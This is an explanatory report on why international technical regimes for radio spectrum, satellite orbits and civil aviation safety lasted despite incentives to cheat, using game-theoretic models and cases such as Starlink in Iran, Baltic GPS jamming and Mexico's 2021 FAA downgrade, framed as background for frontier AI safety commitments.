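# International technical regimes that lasted although members could gain by breaking the rules, and what they show for frontier AI safety commitments

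## Why states break technical agreements, and what counts as keeping them

An international regime is a lasting set of international rules on one subject, together with the bodies that run it. The usual academic definition, from *Structural causes and regime consequences* (Krasner, 1982), is a little wider and covers the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which governments' expectations converge. The regimes for radio frequencies, civil aviation and the ozone layer rest on treaties, while those for bank capital and money laundering rest on standards with no treaty behind them. All five have lasted for decades, although some members could have made money by breaking the rules. How they lasted is now a practical question because the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have made safety commitments that each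 of them could gain by breaking.

"Keeping" an agreement can mean several things. Participation is whether a state joins, and compliance is whether a member does what the rules require. Depth, in the sense that comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, is how far a rule changes what states would otherwise have done. An agreement can have nearly full participation and perfect compliance and still change nothing. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gave the UN climate convention as an example. Only Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia had not joined, and every member complied because the convention did not oblige anyone to cut emissions. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, which did set limits for some members.

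Depth is the hardest of these to measure because it requires guessing what states would otherwise have done. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from states' conduct at the time of signing, or from the trend before it, and admit that either estimate is crude.

Participation and compliance also depend on each other. A state that dislikes a rule can usually give notice and leave. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) therefore argues that deterring breaches achieves little if nothing deters states from leaving. It adds that a credible punishment heavy enough to keep states from leaving will also stop smaller breaches by those who stay.

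### Two problems and their payoffs

Suppose two neighbouring states want a railway across their border, and each must choose a track gauge. State A prefers broad gauge and state B prefers narrow, but a line that changes gauge at the border is worth nothing to either. In each cell of the table, A's yearly gain comes first and B's second.

| | B builds broad | B builds narrow |
|---|---|---|
| A builds broad | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
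| A builds narrow | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is a coordination problem, in which each side wants to follow the common rule once the others do. The two governments may quarrel for years over which gauge to use. But once they have settled on broad, B has no reason to lay narrow track in secret, since its gain would fall from 2 to 0, so neither government needs inspectors.

Now suppose that the same two states share a fish stock and agree on quotas.

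| | B keeps its quota | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its quota | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A overfishes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

State A does better by overfishing, whether or not state B keeps its quota. If B keeps its quota, A gets 5 by overfishing instead of 3; if B overfishes, A gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both overfish and get 1 each instead of 3. This is a cooperation problem, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone cheats than if no one does. Game theorists call it the prisoner's dilemma and call the cheating defection. In international affairs, defection also includes staying outside an agreement to gain at the members' expense.

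In the 1980s political scientists tried to classify subjects of international cooperation as either coordination problems or prisoner's dilemmas. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, and others offered radio and air-traffic conventions as standard examples of coordination. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected that nearly every real agreement contains both problems, because governments first bargain over which version to adopt and then have to enforce it. It is therefore more useful to ask who would gain by breaking a particular rule, and the answer may differ for two rules in the same treaty.

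### When cheating does not pay

If the fishing states met only once, both would overfish. But they meet every year, so each can base its conduct next year on what the other does now. Suppose each keeps its quota until it catches the other cheating, and then overfishes forever. Let T = 5 be a state's payoff in a year when it cheats and the other keeps its quota, R = 3 its yearly payoff when both keep their quotas, and P = 1 its yearly payoff when both overfish. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of payoff next year.

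A state that cheats gains T − R once. From the next year on it loses R − P every year, and since δ + δ² + δ³ and so on adds up to δ / (1 − δ), cheating does not pay when

T − R < (R − P) × δ / (1 − δ).

With the numbers in the table, the agreement holds whenever δ is above one half. A government with a δ of 0.9 would gain 2 and lose 18 by breaking its quota, so it complies.

That result assumes that the neighbour notices within a year. If cheating goes unnoticed for k years, the cheat collects its extra 2 in each of them, and the losses begin only afterwards. Adding up both streams gives a new condition:

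δᵏ > (T − R) / (T − P).

The right-hand side is 2/4, or one half. At a δ of 0.9, the quota holds if the delay is six years (0.9⁶ is about 0.53) but not if it is seven (0.9⁷ is about 0.48). A government that cares less about the future, perhaps because it expects to lose the next election, might have a δ of 0.7. It will keep its quota if it expects to be exposed within a year, but cheat if it expects exposure to take two years (0.7² is 0.49).

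Fearon derived the same condition in continuous time. The agreement holds only while the discount rate multiplied by the lag stays below a limit set by the payoffs, so doubling the lag does as much harm as doubling the discount rate. The lag runs until the others respond, which can be long after they notice. When the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, every exporter knew at once. The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization and won, but its planned retaliation against Florida citrus and other goods was not due until December 2003. The United States lifted the tariffs shortly before that date. Barrett counts this as enforcement that worked, but also suspects that the long wait made breaking the rule look attractive.

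A fast-moving race makes the condition even harder to meet, because a state that cheats may keep its gains. Suppose the numbers are the same, except that an early lead lasts and a state caught cheating still earns 2.5 a year after cooperation collapses, instead of the fishing state's 1. The threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A government with a δ of 0.9 will now cheat unless it expects to be caught within two years, compared with six before. If the lead is worth 3 a year or more, the state loses nothing when cooperation ends, so it will cheat however patient its government is.

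The threat to punish cheating may also not be credible. A state that responds by overfishing forever cuts its own payoff from 3 to 1, along with the cheat's, so it would be tempted to resume cooperating instead. Barrett argues that bigger breaches need harsher punishments, which hurt the punishers more and are therefore less credible. When three or more states are free to renegotiate, full cooperation may be impossible however patient they are. In Fearon's model, patience also makes agreements slower to reach, because governments that expect them to last bargain harder over the terms.

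### Incapacity or temptation

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments seldom treat obeying a treaty as a fresh calculation. In their account, officials follow the existing rule because reopening it takes time and because their own government helped to shape it. As evidence that deliberate breach is rare, the paper cites the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply.

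On this view, most of what looks like cheating has ordinary causes. Sometimes the wording is unclear. World trade rules forbade import quotas, so American trade lawyers devised a "voluntary" arrangement under which Japanese steelmakers limited their own sales to the United States, and Chayes and Chayes leave open whether that broke the rule. Often a government lacks the means to control the firms whose conduct the treaty is meant to govern. Even rich governments fail at this. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, despite export controls in both. Large economic changes also take time. Chayes and Chayes recommend money and technical help, better ways of settling disputes, and enough openness that an offender has to explain itself to the other members. They would keep sanctions for flagrant cases. They acknowledge that states' general willingness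 to comply is a working assumption, since nobody can count every time a state did or did not honour its obligations.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally high but dispute what this proves. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. The counts are equally low, so the board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, without asking whether the under-rehearsed orchestra has switched to easier pieces. High compliance with treaties may mislead in the same way, because states choose their treaties and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break.

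They back the analogy with a model of two states that start with tariffs of 100 percent and consider equal cuts. A state that finds the other cheating returns to high tariffs for a set number of periods. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a 5 percent cut. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but the more important result, that deeper cuts need longer punishment, follows from the same reasoning as the fishing example.

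The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s supports the argument of Downs and colleagues well. It limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, yet two American ships weighed about 36,000, and Japan later built a battleship 95 percent heavier than it had announced. Neither navy lacked the capacity to comply. The deep arms cuts that Washington and Moscow agreed around the end of the Cold War support the argument less well, because those treaties had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues attribute the cuts to the transformation of the Soviet Union, which is plausible, but an explanation of that kind could be used to defend any theory. They concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have contributed more to compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

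Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international treaty limited the oil that a tanker could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could measure it, and captains routinely ignored the limit. In 1978 governments agreed that new tankers must instead have separate ballast tanks, and compliance rose to almost 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that inspectors could easily check. Downs and colleagues add that port authorities could turn away or detain a tanker without the right certificate, which cost its owner some $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fines. Both explanations are needed, because port officials can detain a ship only for a fault they can see, and seeing the fault would have changed little if they could not act on it.

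Evidence can often show which account fits a particular breach. If members break a rule because they cannot keep it, training, money and clearer wording should end the breach. If they break it because they gain by doing so, such help will make them better at breaking it, and only the prospect of a loss will change their behaviour. Chayes and Chayes themselves report that years of urging failed to get Japan to join a temporary halt to whaling, and that it joined once the United States had threatened trade sanctions.

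### What can hold members to a rule

A port that turns away uncertified tankers is applying a market access condition, a rule that admits foreign goods, firms or services only if they, or their home state, meet a standard. In the fishing table, if a state that keeps its quota closes its market to a neighbour that overfishes, and the neighbour loses 3 a year as a result, overfishing while the other state keeps its quota yields 2, less than the 3 from keeping it. If both overfish, neither closes its market, and each still gets 1. Each state now does better by keeping its quota if the other does, so the cooperation problem has become a coordination problem. Barrett describes the same change where treaty members restrict trade with outsiders, which makes joining worthwhile once enough others have joined. The condition works only if members would actually close their markets, even though they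 would also lose something by doing so.

Under mutual recognition, a state accepts another state's certificate or supervision in place of its own check. Firms avoid a second inspection, and each government can withdraw recognition from a careless partner.

Verification means checking whether a member keeps the rules, using evidence beyond the member's own word. In the fishing example, its purpose is to shorten k. Dai notes in a comparison of treaties that practice varies a great deal. The nuclear non-proliferation regime, for example, has both routine and special inspections. A side payment is money or technology given to a state to cover its cost of complying, and it suits members that would otherwise lose by keeping the rule.

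### What "survived" means

If keeping an agreement required perfect compliance, no regime would qualify. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties with the speed limit on American highways, where the average driver goes perhaps ten miles an hour too fast and the police try only to keep speeding within bounds. In this report, a regime "survived" if its rules still governed most conduct after serious breaches.

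The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on missile defence passed that test. It allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, seven hundred kilometres from the Mongolian border and pointing across Siberia. Soviet officials maintained for years that it tracked objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. Throughout the dispute, both governments kept to the central bargain against deploying missile defences, and the United States never seriously pursued withdrawal. The treaty survived the breach, but the United States later gave notice and left in 2002. The Washington Naval Treaty failed the test because its members never brought the cheating under control.

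## Radio frequencies and satellite orbits

Governments wrote the first radio treaty because one company made money by refusing to cooperate, although political scientists usually class radio as a coordination problem. Around 1900, Guglielmo Marconi's London company leased wireless sets to shipowners and supplied the operators, whom it told not to exchange messages with anyone using a rival's equipment except in an emergency. In 1901 it signed a long contract with Lloyd's, the London insurance market, whose signal stations watched the main shipping routes. After that, few shore stations would have answered a ship that used a German set. The refusal pushed new customers towards Marconi's network, which was the largest. The company defended the policy as a fair return on the coast stations it had paid for.

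Germany, whose manufacturers stood to lose most, called a conference in Berlin in August 1903. Nine governments attended, and seven of them agreed that coast stations should accept messages from any ship, whatever its equipment. Britain, where the Marconi company was based, and Italy, which had an exclusive contract with it, did not agree. A second Berlin conference wrote the principle into a treaty in 1906, which 27 states signed. Britain joined after winning the right to exempt some of its stations. The treaty set no penalty for Marconi, but Britain had required a licence for every wireless station since 1904, so its government could make the company obey. In July 1912, less than three months after the Titanic sank, a conference in London extended the duty to messages between ships.

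The 1906 treaty also required governments to report the details of their stations to a bureau in Berne. The present registration system grew out of the bureau's list.

### How a state obtains a frequency or an orbit

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency in Geneva with 194 member states, manages the international use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits under a treaty called the Radio Regulations. The treaty binds every member and sets worldwide frequency allocations and coordination rules, according to a consultation paper by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Posvetovalni dokument o točkah dnevnega reda za Svetovno radijsko konferenco WRC-27* (2026). Members revise it at a conference every three or four years. SatNews (2023) reported that 151 states signed the results of the 2023 conference. The next one opens in Shanghai in October 2027.

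A satellite operator's frequencies pass through five stages.

1. The conference allocates bands. A table in the Regulations divides the spectrum up to 275 gigahertz among kinds of use, such as broadcasting, mobile phones and satellite navigation, with some differences between three regions of the world. Where two uses share a band, the conference may rank one as secondary. Its stations must not disturb the primary users and cannot complain about them.
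2. A government takes up the operator's case. Companies cannot claim frequencies at the ITU themselves, so SpaceX, the American company that runs the Starlink satellite internet service, relies on filings by Norway and the United States.
3. The government coordinates with others. It sends a description of the planned network to the Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU's technical staff, which publishes it. Governments with earlier filings that the newcomer might disturb have four months to object, and engineers from both sides then negotiate power levels, antennas and positions. The date of filing sets the order of priority, so the later filer has to adapt to the earlier one.
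4. The government notifies the Bureau of the final details. The Bureau checks them against the table and the coordination results and enters them in the Master International Frequency Register. Other governments must take a registered frequency into account when they license their own stations, and a newcomer that disturbs it has to stop.
5. The operator brings the frequencies into use within seven years of the first filing. For a geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, this means keeping a satellite that can use those frequencies in position for 90 days. If the operator misses the deadline, the Bureau cancels the entry.

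The ITU cannot fine anyone or order its members to impose sanctions. Disputes that the Bureau cannot settle go to the Radio Regulations Board, whose twelve part-time members the states elect. The Board can publish a finding and urge the offender to stop, but it can take away only an entry in the register. It used this power against China at a meeting that ended on 3 July 2026 (ITU, *Summary of Decisions of 102nd Meeting of the RRB*, 2026). The Bureau had asked for proof that the Chinese satellite network BLMIT-1 was still operating and had sent two reminders. China did not answer, so the Board ordered the network's removal from the register.

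### Why most governments comply

Interference usually hurts the country causing it as well. If a regulator puts a television transmitter on a channel that its neighbour already uses, viewers on both sides of the border get a worse picture, and the neighbour can retaliate the same day by raising its own power. The neighbour notices as soon as the signal fails and can locate the source with direction-finding equipment, whereas in the fishing example a state might overfish for years before its neighbour found out.

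Common bands also make equipment cheaper, because a manufacturer can spread the cost of one design over every country that uses the same frequencies. When the United States put its second-generation mobile phones in different bands from Europe's, European travellers could not use their phones in New York until manufacturers added extra radio circuits. A small country that chose its own band would pay far more for phones, and manufacturers might not make them at all.

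For these reasons governments often ask for more rules. Some satellites now connect directly to ordinary phones under an experimental ITU provision, and Spanish, British and American regulators want the Shanghai conference to replace it with a permanent one (de Looper, 2026, *Regulators look to WRC-27 for direct-to-device rules*). In November 2026 member states strengthened the ITU's role in radio around the Moon (Jewett, 2026, *ITU Calls for Spectrum Work to Support Lunar Missions*).

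The register holds more than two million entries, and the Board's mid-2026 meeting dealt with four interference disputes. That comparison makes the regime look better than it is, because the Bureau and neighbouring countries settle many disputes before they reach the Board, and some victims never complain. One of the four, a British complaint about interference with a BBC shortwave frequency, was already over, since Britain and China had both monitored the frequency and found no further interference.

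Italy is the exception. Its FM stations have disturbed its neighbours' broadcasts for years, and in 2026 it was still starting digital radio stations on frequencies it had not coordinated. France reported that Italy had suspended their talks on FM and had given a European Commission case against it as the reason. The Board told Italy that its difficulties came from its own decision not to apply a 1984 agreement, not from its neighbours. Italy has the engineers to fix the problem, but closing stations would anger Italian owners and listeners, while the people who suffer the interference live and vote abroad. A rebuke from the Board probably does an Italian minister less political harm.

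### Who gets which frequencies

Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that scholars had concentrated on cooperation problems. In communications, states had mostly fought over which of several workable arrangements to adopt, as two neighbouring countries might over a railway gauge. Any of those arrangements would have ended radio interference, so the need to end it cannot explain the choice among them. Krasner thought power explained it better. A strong state could decide who took part in the bargaining, fix the order of moves, or change the others' payoffs through threats and rewards. Where strong states could act without anyone's cooperation, they accepted few rules. The United States, for example, photographed other countries from space without their consent.

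On this view, giving priority to the earliest filer favored countries with the money and engineers to file first. Developing countries, many of them still colonies when others registered the most useful shortwave frequencies, objected that the rule rewarded countries for having started earlier. In 1976 several equatorial states went further and claimed the stretch of geostationary orbit above their own territory, but other governments ignored the claim.

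They did better inside the ITU, where each member has one vote. A 1973 revision of the ITU's founding treaty recognised frequencies and the geostationary orbit as limited resources to which all countries should have equitable access. Conferences in 1985 and 1988 then produced a plan that reserves at least one orbital position and 800 megahertz of spectrum for every member, whether or not it has a satellite. The United States had opposed planning of this kind because the reserved positions might go unused.

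The plan is evidence against a simple version of Krasner's argument, since countries without rockets changed a rule that the richest states preferred. His own version can account for it, because he counted weaker states' votes, and their ability to cause interference, as sources of power. But the plan covered bands that operators hardly used then, and left the crowded commercial bands first come, first served. Weaker states gained reserved positions for future use without stronger states losing what they already had. Many of the reserved positions have never held a satellite, as the United States predicted.

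### Claims on orbit without satellites

In the bands outside the plan, filing early costs little more than a processing fee and gives a government years of priority over everyone who files later. The government can use that priority itself or lease it to others. Governments therefore have a reason to file for satellites that nobody has firm plans to build, which the industry calls paper satellites. Around 1990 Tonga claimed 16 orbital positions on behalf of a company that meant to lease them out. Tonga settled for six after protests, notably from Intelsat, which ran the main international satellite network.

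The seven-year limit is the main defence, but a government can meet it with a temporary satellite. Oman arranged for one to hold its frequencies at 73.5 degrees East until its permanent satellite was ready. The launch vehicle for the temporary satellite was delayed, so Oman missed its December 2025 deadline and asked for an extension to April 2027. The Board praised the clarity of Oman's submission, asked why it had chosen an unproven launch vehicle, and left the entry in place for the time being. The Board evidently sees nothing improper in using a satellite just to hold a place.

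The Board is stricter about delay. It can extend a deadline only for force majeure (an event the operator could neither foresee nor prevent) or for a delay to another satellite on the same rocket. In mid-2026 it refused Australia a two-year extension for a position at 160 degrees East. The operator had chosen a design that depended on untested technology, and the Board held that an operator who knowingly accepts a risk cannot call the result force majeure.

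Large constellations weakened the seven-year limit much more than stand-in satellites did. Under the older practice, a single satellite could bring a filing for thousands into use. To limit such claims, the 2019 conference adopted deployment milestones for constellations in the main commercial bands. The milestone periods begin when the seven years end. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 327,000 satellites, and *One million (paper) satellites* (Falle et al., 2023) reports filings for more than a million between 2017 and 2022.

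| Time after the seven-year limit | Share of the constellation due in orbit | Maximum size if the operator falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | 10 times the number in orbit |
| 5 years | 50% | 2 times the number in orbit |
| 7 years | 100% | the number in orbit |

If a government has filed for 1,000 satellites and its operator has only 60 in orbit at the first milestone, the claim shrinks to 600. If the operator has 200 at the second, the claim shrinks to 400. The operator loses only room for satellites it has not launched. The penalty comes late, however, because one satellite can protect the whole claim for the first nine years.

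Liechtenstein's 3ECOM-1 constellation was a test of the milestones. It was due to reach the second on 10 June 2026, but the rocket its operator had hoped to use failed in January. The operator signed with a new launch company on 12 June, two days after the deadline. The Board had already excused the first milestone in 2023, partly because the operator then had a plan to meet the second. It asked Liechtenstein why the plan had changed and suspended the deadline until its October meeting. In early November the trade publication Space Intel Report reported that the ITU had given the satellite company Open Cosmos more time for its broadband network but had halved the constellation's size. The Bureau can make such a cut by editing the register, without any government's help.

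### Jamming

Losing an entry in the register matters little to a government that wants to block someone else's signal. The ITU's Constitution forbids stations from causing harmful interference to other members. It also lets members run their military radio as they wish, though they must follow the rule against interference as far as they can.

In June 2024 the Board considered complaints from Ukraine and several European Union members about interference with television satellites. In one incident, Russian propaganda replaced the programmes on a children's channel. The complainants traced the interfering signals to Russian territory, and the Board asked Russia to stop. By January 2025 Space Intel Report was citing this case and a dispute over Starlink in Iran as examples of the limits of the ITU's power.

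A wider dispute concerns satellite navigation, which aircraft and ships use to find their position and phone networks use to keep time. Jammers block the signal with noise, and spoofers send a false one. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* collects the Board's decisions. In March 2025 the Board found that measurements had traced interference around the Baltic to Russia, and urged Russia to act. By July it had concluded that Russia was jamming deliberately to protect its infrastructure, and that a war between two states could not excuse endangering lives in other countries. Russia had left some complaints unanswered and merely acknowledged others, and the interference had spread to mobile phone networks in Finland and Lithuania.

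The Board repeated its demand in November 2025, and the ITU published the case on a dedicated web page. In March 2026 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania reported that the interference, which pilots had first encountered at high altitudes, now also occurred at lower ones. Russian and Lithuanian officials met that month, but in July Lithuania was still reporting jamming near the border with Kaliningrad and had received no reply to its complaints. The Board strongly urged Russia to prevent the jamming.

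More than a year of rulings had therefore changed little. The victims knew of the interference and its source at once, so detection was not the obstacle. But nobody imposed a penalty on Russia that came near to outweighing the value of confusing Ukrainian drones. Russia still uses the procedures whose rulings it disregards. At the July 2026 meeting it complained that transmitters in Ukraine had deliberately jammed one of its television satellites since January 2025, and the Board urged Ukraine to comply with the same rules.

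A similar dispute in the Middle East ended in a settlement. Jordan and Egypt complained that jamming from Israel was affecting aircraft and ships, and in early 2025 Israel replied that it could find no matching source on its territory. The Bureau brought the three governments together in July 2025. Israel then promised to jam only against an imminent, verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. By November the Board recorded no further complaints. Israel has working relations with both neighbours and could apparently protect itself with short bursts, whereas Russia faces frequent drone attacks and had little goodwill left to lose in the Baltic states.

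### Starlink in Iran

Under the Radio Regulations, a private transmitter needs a licence from the government of the territory where it stands. This includes Starlink terminals, which send signals to satellites. Iran has licensed none, and in March 2023 it complained to the Board that the service was working on its territory. On 27 October that year, the Board called on Norway and the United States to have the terminals disabled, according to Forrester's *Starlink must stop serving Iran* (2023). The two governments answered that SpaceX had not authorised the use and that the Iranian government might be the user, according to de Selding's *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran*.

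The dispute was then about whether SpaceX could tell where its terminals were. The United States maintained that an operator could not practicably check every one. The Board replied in March 2024 that terminals inside Iran received a warning message in English and Persian, which suggested that the system could already locate them. In later decisions, which appear in ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, the Board pointed out that SpaceX had cut off unauthorised users in other countries. In November 2025 it noted that the company had recently disabled more than 2,500 terminals in a single area. By then Norway's position was that it would not force its operator to act unless the rules explicitly required this.

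In March 2026 the Board found Norway in breach but concluded that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequencies as a punishment. The Board can thus remove a network from the register for lack of use, but not for serving a country that has refused permission. The United States objected that even the Board's requests exceeded its mandate. In July Iran asked again for a suspension. Neither Norway nor the United States replied to the complaint, and the Board repeated its conclusion.

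Many people outside Iran will be glad that the rule has failed here, because Iranians use the terminals to get around state censorship. The Iranian authorities present the terminals as a security threat. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) recounts that in January 2026 Iran's ambassador in Geneva cited the Board's decisions in a letter blaming "terrorist groups" for using Starlink during protests. ASL19, which works on Iranians' access to the internet, also pointed to reports that Iran itself jams Starlink.

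Krasner's argument fits this dispute well. SpaceX can serve Iran without Iranian cooperation, and Iran can withhold little that Norway or the United States would miss. *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador on 4 October 2026 to protest. The Board will report the problem to the Shanghai conference, which could write the explicit requirement that Norway says is missing. That would remove Norway's stated reason for inaction, but unless the conference also lets the Board suspend a network, the United States could ignore the new rule as easily as the old one.

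## Civil aviation safety

Delegates from 52 states met in Chicago in late 1944 to write rules for the air traffic they expected after the war. Their treaty, the Chicago Convention, now has 193 members. Breaches of aviation safety rules are harder to detect than radio interference, which regulators usually notice soon after it starts. Officials at an arrival airport cannot see that a foreign airline's mechanics skipped an inspection six months ago, so the receiving country has to rely on the government that supervises the airline.

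### Whose certificates count

The state that registers an aircraft certifies it as airworthy and licenses its crew. Under Article 33 of the convention, other members must recognise those documents if the registering state's requirements were at least as strict as the international minimum, and may refuse them otherwise (FCDO, 1953). A Kenyan airliner flying to Paris by way of Cairo therefore needs Kenyan certificates and licences but not Egyptian or French ones.

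The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that the convention created, sets the minimum standards. Panels of experts draft each standard, and ICAO's 36-member Council adopts it by a two-thirds vote. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of all ICAO members object, as David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz explain in *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays that Microsoft commissioned after people began proposing ICAO and similar bodies as models for AI.

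Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard it cannot or will not follow. The state must notify ICAO of the difference at once, and ICAO passes the notice to the other members, who can act on it. Until 2006, for example, ICAO's age limit for captains on international airline flights was 60. Britain and several other European countries let captains fly until 65, but France barred those over 60 from its airspace. Articles 39 and 40 apply the same idea to individual aircraft and pilots. Their certificates must list every way they fall short of the standards, and they may then fly abroad only with the permission of the countries on the route.

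According to the Microsoft chapter, a state that has notified a difference from an international standard usually has a motive to drop it later, because other governments may stop approving its airlines. But Article 38 does little against neglect, because a government that copies a standard into its law and then hires too few inspectors to apply it has no difference in its written rules to report.

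### Common procedures and costly inspections

Some of ICAO's standards are nearly self-enforcing. An airliner's collision-avoidance system queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and warns the pilots when one comes too close. If an airline fitted incompatible transponders, other aircraft's systems would not detect its planes, which would endanger its own passengers as well as others. Similarly, once countries have agreed on radio frequencies, landing systems and the standard phrases that pilots and controllers use, no country gains by choosing others. The main breach in this area is the jamming of satellite navigation by armed forces, whose aims are unrelated to the cost of flying.

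Safety oversight is closer to a cooperation problem, because a state can save money by neglecting it. An aviation authority needs inspectors who know each type of aircraft, salaries high enough to keep airlines from hiring them away, and the independence to ground the national airline's planes. A finance minister who cuts the authority's budget saves money this year, while an accident may not follow for ten years, if at all. Foreign passengers and people under the flight path in other countries bear part of the risk. But most victims of a badly supervised airline are likely to be its own country's citizens, so the temptation to neglect oversight is weaker than in the fishing example, and lack of means explains more of the neglect.

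A country that investigates an air accident pays for work that also benefits other countries. Article 26 of the Chicago Convention obliges the state where a foreign aircraft crashes to hold an inquiry if anyone dies or is seriously injured, and every airline that flies the same type can learn from the result. ICAO's auditors gave states an average score of 56.05 per cent for this work in 2022 to 2024. IATA, the airlines' trade association, found that states completed 63 per cent of investigation reports on time for accidents between 2019 and 2023, and African states 19 per cent, according to UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*.

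### ICAO's audits

ICAO has audited its members since 1999 through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP). Auditors ask a country's aviation authority a long list of standard questions about its laws, staff, licensing and inspections, and check the answers against documents and what they see on site. ICAO publishes each country's score, which is the percentage of questions with a satisfactory answer.

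ICAO announced in July 2026 that the world average score in its safety audits reached 69 per cent in 2025. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024* gives an average of 68.67 per cent for the audits of those years, which suggests slow progress. On average, governments fail nearly a third of the questions about standards they have accepted. They do worst at resolving known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff, and inspecting airlines that already hold a licence. All of these require spending every year, whereas a government pays to draft a law only once.

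A government that wants a better ICAO audit score can get one fairly quickly. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*, after its officials carried out ICAO-approved plans to correct the problems auditors had found. Part of the rise may be due to the method, because follow-up missions of this kind mainly recheck the questions a country failed the first time.

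ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) records 20 audit activities and seven postponements in 2025, a pace at which auditors would visit each country about once in ten years. In the fishing example, a fairly patient government kept its quota only if it expected exposure within six years. The comparison is loose, because ICAO also follows data that states send in between visits, and accidents or foreign inspectors can expose a weak authority sooner. But auditors recorded 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985, and an old score can stand for a long time. ICAO is only beginning to consider time limits on past results.

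High scores may also reflect good paperwork. Since August 2026 auditors have asked how authorities check airlines' own safety management, and their training for this stressed the difference between having a procedure on paper and using it. Fatal accidents are still too rare to show whether flying is safer under an authority that scores 90 per cent than under one that scores 60. In 2025 airlines had 2.2 accidents per million departures. Four accidents were fatal, and one of them caused 260 of the year's 387 deaths.

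When auditors find an immediate danger in a country, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern" against it. Only governments can ground an airline or bar it from an airport.

### Penalties from the large markets

The United States began assessing other countries' airline oversight before ICAO did. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began checking whether foreign governments supervised their airlines to ICAO's standards. Many governments disliked being examined by the United States, which made ICAO audits easier for them to accept.

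The FAA assesses every country whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or take part in joint ticketing with American airlines. It rates a country Category 1 if the country meets ICAO's standards and Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight codes.

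The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. Its officials decide which airlines to ban using ICAO's audits, documents from the national authority and spot checks of foreign aircraft at European airports. The bans apply to airlines, but the EU often lists every airline licensed by a country that supervises them badly. If the EU bans an airline after passengers have booked, the seller owes them a refund or another flight.

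Both systems rest on Article 33, under which a state need not recognise certificates issued below the minimum standard. They also do little harm to the states that use them, so Barrett's doubt about whether states will carry out harsh punishments applies less here. When the FAA freezes a country's airlines, American competitors can take the passengers, which may also make a foreign airline suspect that the FAA is protecting those competitors. The penalties work only if the target's airlines want to fly to rich countries. A government whose airlines serve only domestic routes can ignore both lists, and the FAA does not assess it.

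### Mexico, 2021 to 2023

On 25 May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 after a reassessment that ran from October 2020 to February 2021. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021) mentioned several areas of non-compliance without listing them. Category 2 means that a country's laws give its aviation authority too little power to supervise airlines, or that the authority falls short in an area such as technical expertise, trained staff, record-keeping or resolving safety problems.

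Mexican airlines lost business because the FAA had downgraded their government's rating. American tourists were returning to Mexico as the pandemic eased, and American airlines could add flights to meet the demand while Mexican airlines could not. Aeromexico lost the sales its partner Delta had made by selling seats on Aeromexico flights under Delta's code. Volaris and Viva Aerobus, two low-cost airlines that depended on opening new routes, had to look for growth elsewhere. The downgrade cost Delta something too, but far less. All three Mexican airlines now had a strong reason to press their government to spend money on inspectors.

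Mexico took more than two years to regain Category 1, which the FAA restored on 14 September 2023. During that time, the FAA signed technical assistance agreements with the Mexican aviation authority, AFAC, and sent teams of safety experts several times (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023). In spring 2023, Mexico's Congress amended the aviation law to strengthen AFAC. IATA praised the joint work of AFAC and the transport ministry (International Airport Review, *IATA welcomes Mexico's return to FAA's category 1 aviation safety rating*, 2023).

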